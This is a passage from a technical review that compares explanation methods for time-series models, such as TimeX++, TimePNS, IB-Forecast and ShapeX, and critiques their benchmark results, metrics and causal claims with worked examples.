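| AB-CF | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.701 | 0.189 | 0.303 |
| CONFETTI | 0.977 | 0.505 | 0.287 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
| M-CELS | 0.231 | 0.242 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.061 |

CoMTE copies stretches from real series of another class. It always succeeds here, but it replaces the entire heartbeat. TimeX++ changes about 30 values, but it fails in 15% of attempts and has the largest L2 distance of the five methods. Dividing the mean change by the share of observations changed gives about 3.0 per altered value for TimeX++, against about 0.3 for CoMTE, AB-CF and CONFETTI.

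A heartbeat with 30 values moved that far may no longer look like a heartbeat. The paper compares generated series with real ones only for attribution, so that comparison doesn't show whether the counterfactuals are realistic.

The counterfactual results don't support the abstract's claim that TimeX++ consistently outperforms competing methods. In the targeted test, AB-CF has a validity of 1.000 on all six datasets, while TimeX++ ranges from 0.848 to 0.985. The discussion's narrower claim, that TimeX++ stays much closer to the original series than CoMTE and AB-CF do, is true by L2 distance on LowVar and Epilepsy, but TimeX++ is further away than both on ECG, SeqComb-UV and SeqComb-MV.

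TimeX++ does best on Epilepsy, where it has the highest confidence, 0.924, and changes 14% of the observations, while CoMTE changes nearly all of them and reaches 0.852. TimeX++ also does well in the untargeted test, where a change to any other label counts as a success. Its validity there was 1.000 and its confidence at least 0.999 on all four synthetic datasets.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the measures conflict and that methods should be judged by the Pareto frontier, the set of methods that no rival matches or beats on every measure. This is reasonable, but all five methods are on the frontier for ECG, so this criterion doesn't single out TimeX++. Someone who wants a short list of places to look may prefer TimeX++, while someone who wants a realistic example of the other class may prefer CoMTE.

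Speed is a clearer advantage. TimeX++ took 0.14 seconds to produce the counterfactuals for one split of the Epilepsy dataset, compared with 23 seconds for CoMTE and 4,520 seconds for CONFETTI. These times exclude training, which takes longer for counterfactuals than for attribution, by a factor that depends on the number of classes.

The paper also adds random noise to finished counterfactuals. With noise at half the time steps, the validity of TimeX++'s counterfactuals stayed above 0.8 on FreqShapes and LowVar. This shows that they lie well beyond the model's decision boundary, as their high confidence suggests, but not that the changes are meaningful, because a meaningless change can also push a series far across the boundary.

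One ablation bears on attribution too. The penalty on jumps in the mask improved counterfactuals on FreqShapes but made them worse on ECG, which Zheng and colleagues explain by important ECG patterns lying in several separate stretches. In attribution, the same penalty had improved agreement with the QRS complex, which is a single stretch. The transformer may therefore rely on more of the heartbeat than the ground truth marks. (The paper's attribution scores themselves repeat those of 2024.)

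### Sufficient and necessary masks

TimeX and TimeX++ look for a mask that preserves the prediction when the rest of the series is gone. Ma and colleagues call such a mask sufficient. A mask is necessary if removing the highlighted observations changes the prediction. They adapt both terms from Judea Pearl's theory of causation and combine them in the probability of necessity and sufficiency:

$$\mathrm{PNS}(M)=P\bigl(\hat y^{\,do(M)}=\hat y\ \text{ and }\ \hat y^{\,do(\bar M)}\neq\hat y\bigr)$$

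Here ŷ is the original prediction, do(M) keeps the highlighted observations and fills the rest with random noise, and do(M̄) does the reverse. Suppose that, out of 100 random fillings, keeping the highlighted part preserves the prediction in 90, removing it changes the prediction in 70, and both happen in 65. The PNS is then 0.65. The probability of necessity is the share of the 90 fillings where keeping the part preserved the prediction in which removing it also changed the prediction, or 65/90 = 0.72. The probability of sufficiency is the share of the 70 fillings where removing the part changed the prediction in which keeping it also preserved the prediction, or 65/70 = 0.93.

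The two properties come apart when a signal is redundant. In some heart attacks, one stretch of the ECG, the ST segment, rises in the leads that face the damaged muscle and falls in the opposite leads. Consider two classifiers, one that accepts either sign as proof of a heart attack and one that uses only the rise:

| Input | Accepts either sign | Uses only the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rise kept | Heart attack | Heart attack |
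| Only the fall kept | Heart attack | No heart attack |
| Only the rise removed | Heart attack | No heart attack |
| Only the fall removed | Heart attack | Heart attack |

For the classifier that accepts either sign, a mask that keeps only the rise is sufficient but not necessary, because the fall alone also gives the diagnosis. TimeX++ could highlight just one of the two signs and still have perfect label consistency, so its map might omit half of what the classifier responds to.

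Ma and colleagues use the same two signs, but they describe a classifier that keeps its diagnosis when given only the fall and reverses it when the rise is removed. Neither classifier in the table behaves like this. Removing only the rise leaves the fall in place, so the diagnosis could change only if some other part of the trace counted against it. If a classifier ignores the fall, a sufficiency test already rejects a mask that contains only the fall.

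Necessity can also mislead. With the either-sign classifier, removing only one sign has no effect, so each would score zero even though together they decide the outcome. Testing them together solves this, but a mask that contains both signs is also sufficient and necessary for the classifier that uses only the rise. A high PNS therefore doesn't guarantee that everything in a mask matters.

### Intervening on hidden factors

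TimePNS, proposed by Ma and colleagues, has two training stages. The first trains a mask much as TimeX++ does, except that it fills the gaps with noise and runs the model being explained directly on the result, without a conditioner. This stage also trains a network that encodes each series as a set of hidden factors, reconstructs the series from them, and learns how the factors affect one another over time.

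In the second stage, TimePNS sets one hidden factor at one time step to a reference value and calculates the effect on the other factors. For example, if each value of a factor is 0.8 times the previous value plus a random disturbance, then lowering the factor by 1 with the disturbances held fixed lowers its next value by 0.8 and the one after by 0.64. TimePNS then converts the factors back into a series and runs the model being explained on it. The factor's necessity score is the resulting drop in the probability of the original class. TimePNS uses these scores to train a gate over the hidden factors, and feeds the gated factors into the network that produces the mask.

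Changing hidden factors can avoid the impossible combinations that WinIT creates when it replaces one blood-pressure figure and leaves the other. If one factor stands for the patient's blood pressure, lowering it lowers both figures. But this doesn't show which figure the model uses. In the heart-attack example, a factor for the damaged muscle would change the rise and the fall together, so its score would be the same even if the classifier used only one of them.

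The score also compares the model's output on the original series with its output on a reconstructed one. An inaccurate reconstruction can lower the probability even if the factor has no effect. Comparing two reconstructions, one with the intervention and one without, would remove this error.

The AUPRC values on three synthetic datasets were as follows. The table gives two rows for TimeX++, because the scores that Ma and colleagues report for it are lower than those published by Liu and colleagues:

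| Method | SeqComb-MV | LowVar | FreqShapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.832 |
| TimeX++ in the TimePNS comparison | 0.666 | 0.896 | 0.829 |
| TimeX++ as first published | 0.759 | 0.947 | 0.891 |
| TimePNS | 0.746 | 0.919 | 0.857 |

TimePNS leads on all three datasets in its own comparison but would trail the published TimeX++ scores on all three. The two sets of TimeX++ scores may differ because of how each group trained the explained model or TimeX++. But the TimeX scores match the earlier publication, so the comparison seems to combine old results with new ones. These datasets are also a poor test of necessity. In SeqComb-MV, for instance, the class depends on two stretches in combination, so neither is redundant.

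A more relevant test compares the observations on which two methods disagree. Ma and colleagues took the top 25% of observations from TimePNS and from another method, and kept those that only one of the two had selected. The two resulting sets are necessarily the same size, which makes the comparison fair. They replaced each set with noise and measured the change in the probability of the true class. Among samples that the model classified confidently, replacing the observations selected only by TimePNS caused the larger change in five of six comparisons with TimeX and TimeX++. This is better evidence for TimePNS than the AUPRC scores, although the noise may itself affect the model.

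The paper also shows one Epilepsy recording in which each method highlights half of the time steps. All the masks preserved the prediction, but removing the half that TimeX chose lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001, against 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. One recording isn't enough to rank the methods, but it shows that a mask can cover half of a series and pass a sufficiency test without being necessary for the prediction. Checking for this requires extra computation because TimePNS has to run the explained model again for every intervention during training, which Ma and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

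### Why a forecast needs a conditional bottleneck

In *Optimal Information Retention for Time-Series Explanations*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that an explanation should leave out irrelevant patterns and include all the important ones. They define both goals using conditional mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another once a third is known. Their method, ORTE, learns a binary mask using a contrastive loss, and they report that its explanations are more accurate and complete than those of the baselines.

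Zheng, Cheng and colleagues use conditioning for a different reason, which comes from the nature of forecasting. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand depends mostly on the usual level, the usual size of the swings and the daily cycle. An ordinary bottleneck would have to spend most of its information on these, although a user could see them in a simple chart. The conditional version takes them as given:

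$$\min_E\; -I(E;Y\mid C)+\beta\, I(X;E\mid C)$$

E is the explanation, Y the future values, X the past values and C the context that the model discloses separately, namely each sensor's level, scale and seasonal profile. The saving is exact, because C is computed from X:

$$I(X;E)=I(C;E)+I(X;E\mid C)$$

If an explanation carries 12 bits of information about the past and 8 of them are about the context, the ordinary bottleneck penalizes all 12 bits, while the conditional bottleneck penalizes only the remaining 4. The mask can then focus on what is unusual about the current period, such as a sudden rise in demand.

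The resulting model, IB-Forecast, subtracts the level and the learned daily cycle from the past values and divides by the scale. It cuts the result into patches of 12 time steps. A small transformer opens or closes a gate for each patch of each sensor, and a second network forecasts from the open patches alone. The model then adds the cycle and level back. It therefore treats a closed patch as having followed its usual pattern, which is a more natural way to remove data than filling the gap with zeros or noise.

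The loss also contains a budget term that pushes the average gate probability towards a share the user chooses. When Zheng, Cheng and colleagues removed this term on ETTh1, the electricity-transformer dataset, every gate opened, so the KL penalty, which IB-Forecast takes from the graph method of Miao and colleagues, didn't keep the mask small by itself. This agrees with the analysis of the same penalty in TimeX++. Removing the seasonal profile raised the forecasting error by 10% and the share of open gates from 14% to 24%, so conditioning on the profile does help keep the mask small.

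IB-Forecast explains only its own forecasts. A company that already uses another forecaster would have to replace it to use IB-Forecast's explanations, whereas TimeX++ could explain the existing forecaster if given access to its gradients.

### What the forecasting results show

Averaged over five datasets, IB-Forecast had a squared error of 0.344, compared with 0.343 for TQNet, the best black-box forecaster, and 0.358 for PatchDecomp, the next-best interpretable one. The paper combines this result with the finding that the model needs only 14–20% of the observations, but the two results seem to come from different training settings, since the paper applies the 20% budget in the explanation studies and only the KL penalty elsewhere. With the budget applied, squared error was up to 3.5% higher than for a model that uses all the observations, which is still a small loss. On Traffic, which has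 862 sensors, the error was 9% higher than TQNet's.

The figure of 14–20% also leaves out the context. The level is the average of all 96 past values, so raising one value by 96 units raises the level by 1 and shifts the forecast, even if the mask excludes that value. The gate network also takes the whole series as input. Because it trains together with the forecasting network, its choice of which patches to open could convey information about the closed ones, much like the signalling problem in the ordinary bottleneck. The mask is therefore faithful only in a narrower sense: the values in closed patches have no effect once the context and the gates are fixed.

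To measure faithfulness, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues remove the highlighted inputs and record how far the forecast moves, then keep only those inputs and record how far it moves again. These are numerical versions of necessity and sufficiency. The score is the first movement minus the second, each relative to the movement when everything is removed:

| Method | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
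| IB-Forecast's own mask | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Removal of one patch at a time | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| TIMING | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.771 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |

The mask has a built-in advantage because the test replaces removed values with the usual pattern, as a closed gate already does inside the model, so the forecast should barely change when only the open patches remain. The gradient methods had to work on a version of the model with soft gates. The scores confirm that the architecture works as designed, but they don't show that a bottleneck would explain an ordinary forecaster better than gradients do. The comparison also leaves out TimeX and TimeX++.

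A synthetic test checks whether IB-Forecast identifies the evidence that affects the future when a similar signal is also present. Each series can contain a short pulse that affects the future and a weaker, noisier copy of it elsewhere. Only the original pulse counts as ground truth. IB-Forecast reached an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.827 for removing patches one at a time and 0.815 for PatchDecomp. AUROC is the probability that a ground-truth observation scores higher than another observation, and it is 0.5 for a random ranking. In the version without the copy, however, IB-Forecast's average precision was 0.471, against 0.755 for PatchDecomp, because it tends to select extra patches around each pulse.

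The result with the copy depends heavily on β, the weight of the bottleneck. At β = 0.1 the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.88, but at β = 0.02 the model relied on the copy, so the AUROC was between 0.09 and 0.36. A mask that highlights the copy then accurately explains a model that relies on the wrong signal, so this test measures what the forecaster learned more than how faithful its explanation is. The real-data experiments use β = 0.02 on every dataset except one. The best value may well differ between datasets, but real data has no ground truth for checking whether the model relies on a copy.

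## What changes when whole segments are scored with Shapley values?

IB-Forecast keeps or removes 12 time steps at once, while WinIT, TimeX and TimeX++ score observations one by one. Several Shapley methods also group time steps, treating each segment as a single player in the game behind the Shapley value and giving it one score. ShapeX, which Huang, Jin and colleagues introduced in *SHAPEX* (2025), has the most elaborate way of choosing segments. It learns short patterns from the data and cuts each series where they match.

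### Why single time steps make poor players

A Shapley method may have to run the explained model on every subset of players, called a coalition, and each added player doubles the number of coalitions. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explained a bank's fraud detector whose median input was about 139 events long. With each event as a player, a typical input had about 2¹³⁹ coalitions, and a sample of 32,000 covers about 10⁻³⁶ per cent of them. The resulting scores were unstable, with a standard deviation over ten runs of 1.71 times their mean.

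Scores for single steps also tend to be small and scattered. In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022) point out that the Shapley value divides the joint contribution of dependent inputs among them. If the 45 time steps of a QRS complex together raise the probability of a label by 0.45, each step gets 0.01 on average, which sampling error can easily hide. Scored as a single player, the complex would get about 0.45. Huang and colleagues add that removing isolated steps disrupts the local shape of the series. Such a test measures the effect of damaging a pattern more than the effect of removing it.

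### TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP

TimeSHAP treats each time step, with all its sensor values, as one player. To reduce the number of players, it merges the oldest steps into a single player. It chooses which steps to merge by moving a dividing line back from the newest step, treating the older and newer parts as two players, and stopping when the older part's Shapley value is close enough to zero. Two players have only four coalitions, so each check takes little computation. With a threshold of 0.025, the median sequence shrank from about 139 players to 14, and the relative standard deviation fell from 1.71 to 0.98.

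Nayebi and colleagues object that the important steps may come early. TimeSHAP would usually detect such steps, because an important early part stays above the threshold. But it could then merge very few events and would save little time. It could also wrongly merge early events whose effects cancel, such as one that adds 0.3 to the output and one that subtracts 0.3.

WindowSHAP divides each sensor's readings into windows and has three versions. The stationary version uses windows of equal length. The sliding version moves one window along the series, scores the readings inside it against those outside it at each position, and averages the scores of overlapping windows. The dynamic version starts with the whole series as one window and halves any window whose score exceeds a threshold. For hospital records with 62 variables and 120 hourly steps, ten-hour windows reduce the number of units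 to score from 7,440 to 744, and Nayebi and colleagues report that this cut computing time by 80%.

Cancellation is a problem for the dynamic version too. If the first half of a window raises the predicted risk by 0.3 and the second half lowers it by 0.3, the window scores about zero and the algorithm never divides it. Nayebi and colleagues count cancellation between neighbouring steps as an advantage. That is reasonable only when the opposing scores are noise.

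### How ShapeX finds its segments

A window of fixed length may cut a QRS complex in two or merge it with the T wave. ShapeX tries to avoid this with shapelets. A shapelet was originally a short piece of a real series that helps distinguish one class from the others. In ShapeX, it is a short pattern learned during training.

Each shapelet serves as a convolution kernel: ShapeX slides it along the series and calculates how well it matches the values around each time step. A softmax then converts the match values I at time t into shares that add up to 1 across the N shapelets:

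$$A_n(t)=\frac{\exp I_n(t)}{\exp I_1(t)+\dots+\exp I_N(t)}$$

These shares form the activation map. If three shapelets have match values of 3, 1 and 0, their shares are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Match values of 0, −2 and −3 give the same shares. A high activation therefore means that one shapelet fits better than the others, though all of them may fit badly.

Training uses three losses. The first trains the activation map to predict the true class labels. The second pulls each shapelet towards the part of each series that it matches best. The third is supposed to keep the shapelets different from one another, but the printed formula, max(0, δ − similarity), does the opposite. With δ = 0.5, it gives two identical shapelets no penalty and two unrelated ones a penalty of 0.5. This is probably an error in the notation, since removing the loss lowered AUPRC on the ECG data from 0.723 to 0.367.

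To explain a new series, ShapeX gives each shapelet a segment made up of the time steps where the shapelet's share exceeds a threshold. The published definition doesn't require these steps to be adjacent, so a shapelet that matches two heartbeats can produce a segment in two pieces, which the Shapley calculation treats as one player.

ShapeX removes a segment by drawing a straight line between the values at its ends. If a segment begins at 0.2 and ends at 0.6 four steps later, its values become 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, even if there was a tall spike in between. The line avoids the sudden jumps that zeros can create at the edges, but a heartbeat without its spike may still be out-of-distribution. Replacing a flat stretch with a line also changes almost nothing, which hides the importance of flat stretches, much as a zero baseline does for IG.

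### A heartbeat with three segments

Suppose ShapeX divides a heartbeat into the P wave (a small bump before the spike), the QRS complex and the T wave. The explained model gives these invented probabilities of "left bundle branch block" for the eight coalitions:

| Segments kept | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| P | 0.10 |
| QRS | 0.40 |
| T | 0.40 |
| P and QRS | 0.46 |
| P and T | 0.40 |
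| QRS and T | 0.88 |
| P, QRS and T | 0.94 |

The QRS complex joins first in a third of all orders and adds 0.30. It joins after only the P wave in a sixth of them and adds 0.36, after only the T wave in another sixth and adds 0.48, and last in the remaining third, where it adds 0.54. Its Shapley value is the weighted average:

$$\phi_{QRS}=\tfrac13(0.30)+\tfrac16(0.36)+\tfrac16(0.48)+\tfrac13(0.54)=0.42$$

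The same calculation gives 0.39 for the T wave and 0.03 for the P wave. The three values add up to 0.84, the difference between keeping all the segments and keeping none.

The published formula replaces everything outside the chosen segments, including steps that belong to no segment. The 0.94 is therefore the probability when only the three waves remain, which may differ from the probability for the original heartbeat. Comparing the two would be useful, because a large gap would mean the model uses something no shapelet covers.

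ShapeX finally takes the absolute value of each score and divides it equally among the segment's time steps. If the QRS complex has 45 steps and the T wave has 78, each QRS step gets 0.0093 and each T-wave step gets 0.0050. Taking absolute values hides whether a segment raised or lowered the probability. Dividing by length has better support, because Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* that it improved most evaluation scores, especially when segments differed greatly in length.

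Three segments form only eight coalitions, which are easy to run, but 20 segments form more than a million. ShapeX therefore uses only coalitions of segments that are directly or indirectly connected in time to the one it is scoring. Huang and colleagues say that this reduces the computation per segment from the order of N! to the order of N, but they do not define "connected" precisely.

Suppose it means that the segments must form an unbroken run. For the P wave, ShapeX would then skip the coalition that contains only the T wave. A simple average over the remaining coalitions, as in the paper's estimator, gives 0.04 for the P wave, 0.42 for the QRS complex and 0.42 for the T wave. The T wave now ties with the QRS complex. The scores add up to 0.88 instead of 0.84, so the shortcut loses completeness, one of the main reasons for using Shapley values.

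### Results against TimeX, TimeX++, WinIT and IG

Huang and colleagues built four synthetic datasets with planted patterns. The class depends on the number of patterns in the MCC datasets and on their type in the MTC datasets. The patterns are as tall as the background in the versions marked E and taller in those marked H. The AUPRC values were as follows, with a convolutional network as the explained model except in the last column:

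| Method | MCC-E | MCC-H | MTC-E | MTC-H | ECG | ECG (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeX | 0.620 | 0.810 | 0.695 | 0.679 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| TimeX++ | 0.318 | 0.196 | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
| TimeX | 0.261 | 0.311 | 0.141 | 0.232 | 0.640 | 0.472 |
| WinIT | 0.151 | 0.166 | 0.151 | 0.132 | 0.396 | 0.305 |
| IG | 0.339 | 0.410 | 0.343 | 0.353 | 0.495 | 0.418 |

ShapeX leads in every column, by a wide margin on the synthetic data and by about 0.05 on the ECG data. IG beats both TimeX and TimeX++ on all four synthetic datasets, and does so again when the explained model is an LSTM. When the explained model is a transformer, TimeX beats IG on all four. The ranking of these older methods therefore depends on the model they explain.

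The synthetic data suit ShapeX because the signal consists of unbroken, recurring shapes, which are what shapelets are meant to capture. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, acknowledge that their segment method has a similar advantage on their own synthetic data. ShapeX also has a weakness in precision that AUPRC does not show. It recovers more of the signal than IG but also highlights more irrelevant steps. On MTC-H with the convolutional network, its average recall is 0.893 against 0.366 for IG, while its average precision is 0.425 against 0.648.

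The largest test uses the UCR archive, a public collection of univariate classification datasets from many fields. Huang and colleagues replaced the lowest-scored time steps and measured how well the model still separated the classes. On average over 112 datasets (an appendix gives the number as 114), ShapeX preserved performance best at every proportion of steps replaced. No method won on every dataset. The size of ShapeX's average lead is hard to judge because the paper plots the averages without listing them. The comparison leaves out a few datasets on which TimeX and TimeX++ failed to train.

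ShapeX took 129 seconds to produce explanations for MCC-E, compared with 13 for TimeX++, 50 for IG and 168 for WinIT. Unlike TimeX++, ShapeX needs the explained model's predictions but not its gradients. It also needs labelled data and a separate training stage for the shapelets.

### Does it matter where the boundaries fall?

When Huang and colleagues replaced their segments with equal-length ones on two real datasets, occlusion test results got worse. Papadeas and colleagues found much less benefit from careful boundaries when they compared equal-length segments with seven algorithms that detect changes in the data, using five datasets and four classifiers. The number of segments mattered more than the algorithm, and equal-length segments usually did at least as well as the others.

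Kim and Park's results are mixed. They scored explanations of a forecasting model by how much its error grew as they removed the highest-scored observations. When they grouped related sensors, boundaries placed at changes in the data scored 25.9, against 23.3 for the same number of equal windows. When they treated each sensor separately, equal windows did better, at 20.8 against 18.2. Neither study tested learned shapelets, so these results don't refute the one for ShapeX, but they suggest that two datasets are too few to establish it.

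### Do the segments reflect the model or the data?

ShapeX derives the shapelets from the series and their true labels, and only then runs the explained model on the coalitions. The segments therefore show which patterns distinguish the classes in the data, and the explained model may use different ones.

In an ablation on the ECG data, Huang and colleagues used the activation map itself as the explanation, without running the explained model. This gave an AUPRC of 0.698, compared with 0.723 for the full method and 0.660 for TimeX++. A map computed without the explained model therefore recovered the QRS complex better than TimeX++ did. On MCC-E, the activation map reached 0.610 and the full method 0.641.

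Average recall on the ECG data rose from 0.385 to 0.696 with the full method. This may be because the method gives every step in a segment the same score, which would raise recall even if the score didn't reflect the model. Huang and colleagues could separate the effect of shared scores from that of Shapley values by scoring each segment by its average activation instead.

They also report that ShapeX's results barely change with the model being explained. On the ECG data, its AUPRC is 0.723 for the transformer, 0.720 for the convolutional network and 0.721 for the LSTM, while IG's ranges from 0.418 to 0.504. They take this as a sign of robustness, but a map that depends mostly on the data would also produce similar scores across models. All three networks may really rely on the QRS complex, so the figures can't show which explanation is right.

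The Shapley step provides some protection. If the model ignores the QRS complex, removing it changes nothing and its score is zero, however well a shapelet matches it. But if the model relies on the T wave and no shapelet covers it, the T wave can't receive a score, and the map would rank the available segments by their small effects. Training the shapelets on the explained model's predictions instead of the true labels would make the segments match the model's behaviour more closely. One test would be to randomise the model's weights and see whether the map changes.

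### Are the scores causal effects?

Huang and colleagues argue that ShapeX shows what causes a prediction, whereas most explanation methods show only correlations. They support this by proving that its Shapley values equal a conditional average treatment effect, which in medicine is the average effect of a treatment among patients with given characteristics. In ShapeX, the treatment is keeping a segment, the outcome is the model's output, and the given characteristics are the other segments that remain.

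The claim is correct in a limited sense. Changing a model's input and running it again is an intervention, so the change in output is an effect of the change in input. But the proof mostly renames the terms of the Shapley formula. The same argument would apply to equal-length segments or single observations, so it gives no reason to prefer shapelets.

The proof also assumes that a segment's effect doesn't depend on which other segments are present. This is false in the heartbeat example, where the QRS complex adds 0.30 alone and 0.54 when both other waves are present. If the assumption held, one comparison per segment would be enough, without averaging over coalitions. The assumption is unnecessary for the proof, since one can run the model on each coalition.

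However, averaging makes Shapley values harder to interpret. Removing the QRS complex from the series with all three waves has an effect of 0.54, but the complex's Shapley value is 0.42. Each effect also depends on what replaces the segment, so a straight line and a row of zeros may give different results.

Huang and colleagues state that the effects are on the model's prediction, not the true outcome, but they blur this distinction in their case studies. In a dataset of finger-bone outlines, ShapeX highlights the region around the growth plate, which doctors use to judge whether a bone is mature, and the paper presents this as evidence of causal structure. The highlighted region matches medical knowledge, but the model may have used another part of the outline.

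### Series with several sensors

The main version of ShapeX handles only one sensor, so it suits a single-lead ECG but not an intensive-care monitor with 28 sensors. Huang and colleagues leave the extension to several sensors for future work.

Kim and Park's GroupSegment-SHAP first groups sensors that depend on one another in the training data. It then divides each group's series wherever the distribution of its values changes, and gives each resulting block a Shapley value, treating the blocks as players. This addresses a problem with WinIT, which removed one blood-pressure figure and left the other in place. If the two figures belong to the same group, GroupSegment-SHAP removes both, but its score doesn't show which of them the model used.

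In removal tests on four datasets, GroupSegment-SHAP did better than TimeSHAP, WindowSHAP and three other Shapley methods. On twelve-lead ECGs it scored 0.171, against 0.132 for the next-best method and 0.087 for WindowSHAP. The comparison doesn't include WinIT, TimeX or TimeX++.

### How Shapley methods compare with WinIT and TimeX

There is little direct evidence. The best comparison is in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, where Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested TimeSHAP, WinIT and IG on five models of intensive-care data. They replaced the highest-scored readings with the patient's nearest other readings of the same variable and measured the change in the prediction. The average change was 0.009 to 0.029 for TimeSHAP, 0.020 to 0.032 for WinIT and 0.031 to 0.067 for IG. WinIT beat TimeSHAP on every model, and IG beat both.

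The test may put both time-series methods, WinIT and TimeSHAP, at a disadvantage. WinIT suits models that predict at every time step, but the models tested each make one prediction from 48 hours of data. TimeSHAP gives a reading its own score only if it comes from an important sensor at an important time step, but the test ranks all readings individually.

Huang and colleagues' tables allow an indirect comparison of Shapley scoring with TimeX and TimeX++, because they include CoRTX, which Oublal and colleagues note tries to match Shapley scores. With a transformer as the explained model, CoRTX had an AUPRC of 0.374 on the ECG data, above WinIT's 0.305 but below TimeX's 0.472 and TimeX++'s 0.660. On MCC-E, CoRTX beat all three, scoring 0.476 against 0.369 for the next best, TimeX. CoRTX only approximates Shapley values, so a poor result may come from the approximation rather than from Shapley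 scoring itself.

Nayebi and colleagues compared WindowSHAP only with TimeSHAP and KernelSHAP, a general-purpose method for estimating Shapley values. Huang and colleagues didn't compare ShapeX with TimeSHAP or WindowSHAP, so we can't tell from their results how much of ShapeX's lead over TimeX++ comes from Shapley values and how much from the learned shapelets.

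## How well do the explainers recover known signals?

Most of the AUPRC figures quoted so far come from five datasets that Queen and colleagues put together to test TimeX. They took one from the MIT-BIH heartbeat recordings and generated the other four, so they know exactly where the class signal is in those four. Liu and colleagues used the same five datasets for TimeX++, as did Zheng and colleagues in 2026. Much of the evidence that TimeX and TimeX++ improve on older methods therefore comes from these datasets.

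### The five datasets

Each synthetic series starts as background noise, into which Queen and colleagues insert a pattern that determines the class. Every dataset has four classes, with 5,000 training samples and 1,000 test samples:

| Dataset | Time steps | Sensors | What distinguishes the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 50 | 1 | Spikes point up or down and recur every 10 or every 17 steps |
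| SeqComb-UV | 200 | 1 | Two stretches of 10 to 20 steps both rise, both fall, or do one of each; the fourth class has neither |
| SeqComb-MV | 200 | 4 | As in SeqComb-UV, but the stretches are on randomly chosen sensors |
| LowVar | 200 | 2 | A quiet stretch lies on the first or second sensor, at a level of 1.5 or −1.5 |

The ground truth is the inserted pattern. On the last two datasets, an explainer has to identify the right sensor as well as the right time. Queen and colleagues consider LowVar a harder test because the low-variance stretch doesn't stand out as an anomaly, and they argue that a simple change-detection algorithm couldn't find it. That last claim seems too strong, since some of these algorithms are designed to detect changes in variance.

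For the ECG data, the ground truth is the QRS complex of each abnormal beat. Two cardiologists checked the beat labels in the original database, but a software package, NeuroKit, located the complexes. A map can therefore score lower because its start or end for a complex differs from the software's. The papers also describe the dataset inconsistently. Queen and colleagues say they use three labels but list five classes in a table, and Zheng and colleagues list two classes for the same 92,511 samples.

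### AUP and AUR

Besides AUPRC, all three papers report the area under the precision curve (AUP) and the area under the recall curve (AUR), which they take from Crabbé and van der Schaar:

$$\mathrm{AUP}=\int_0^1 P(\tau)\,d\tau \qquad\qquad \mathrm{AUR}=\int_0^1 R(\tau)\,d\tau$$

P(τ) and R(τ) are the precision and recall when every observation with a score of at least τ counts as highlighted. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it depends only on the order of the scores. AUP and AUR are the areas under the curves of precision and recall against τ, so they also depend on the size of the scores.

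Suppose a series has four observations, of which the first two are the ground truth, and a map scores them 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Thresholds up to 0.2 highlight all four observations, for a precision of 1/2. Thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 highlight three, for a precision of 2/3, and higher ones highlight only correct observations. AUP is therefore 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80. Squaring the scores or taking their square roots leaves their order unchanged, but it changes both AUP and AUR:

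| Scores | AUPRC | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Squared: 1, 0.64, 0.25, 0.04 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Square roots: 1, 0.89, 0.71, 0.45 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

AUR has a simpler meaning than its definition suggests. An observation with score m counts as highlighted for every threshold from 0 to m, so it contributes m to the integral. If A is the set of ground-truth observations, then

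$$\mathrm{AUR}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[m_i\ge\tau]\,d\tau=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}m_i$$

AUR is the average score of the ground-truth observations. The other observations don't affect it, so a map that scores every observation 1 has a perfect AUR.

This explains some odd results in the ablations. On the ECG data, AUR rose from 0.446 to 0.550 when Queen and colleagues trained TimeX with behaviour consistency alone, and from 0.460 to 0.631 when Liu and colleagues removed the reference-distance loss from TimeX++. AUPRC fell sharply in both cases. On SeqComb-MV with an LSTM, TimeX had the highest AUR of four methods (0.475) in the run that failed to converge. The mask penalty pulls every probability towards 0.5, so an uninformative map can have an AUR of about 0.5, which is higher than that of many good maps.

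Queen and colleagues describe AUPRC as combining AUP and AUR, but the example shows that it doesn't, because AUPRC stays at 1 while the other two change. This matters for the headline counts, which treat each of the three measures on each of the four synthetic datasets as a separate comparison. TimeX comes first in 10 of 12 comparisons, and TimeX++ in 9 of 12. Liu and colleagues also apply a Friedman test, which checks whether several methods rank differently across a set of cases, and find a highly significant difference. Their 12 cases aren't independent, because each dataset contributes three measures of the same maps. The test also shows only that the methods differ somewhere, which would be true even if TimeX and TimeX++ were equally good.

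AUP and AUR are also awkward for comparing different kinds of method. TimeX outputs probabilities, but the scores of Integrated Gradients and WinIT don't always lie between 0 and 1. Those scores have to be rescaled first, and the choice of scale affects AUP and AUR but not AUPRC.

### IG, Dynamask, WinIT, TimeX and TimeX++

With a transformer as the explained model, the AUPRC values are as follows:

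| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.869 | 0.418 |
| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 | 0.314 | 0.139 | 0.328 |
| WinIT | 0.507 | 0.457 | 0.281 | 0.167 | 0.305 |
| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.472 |
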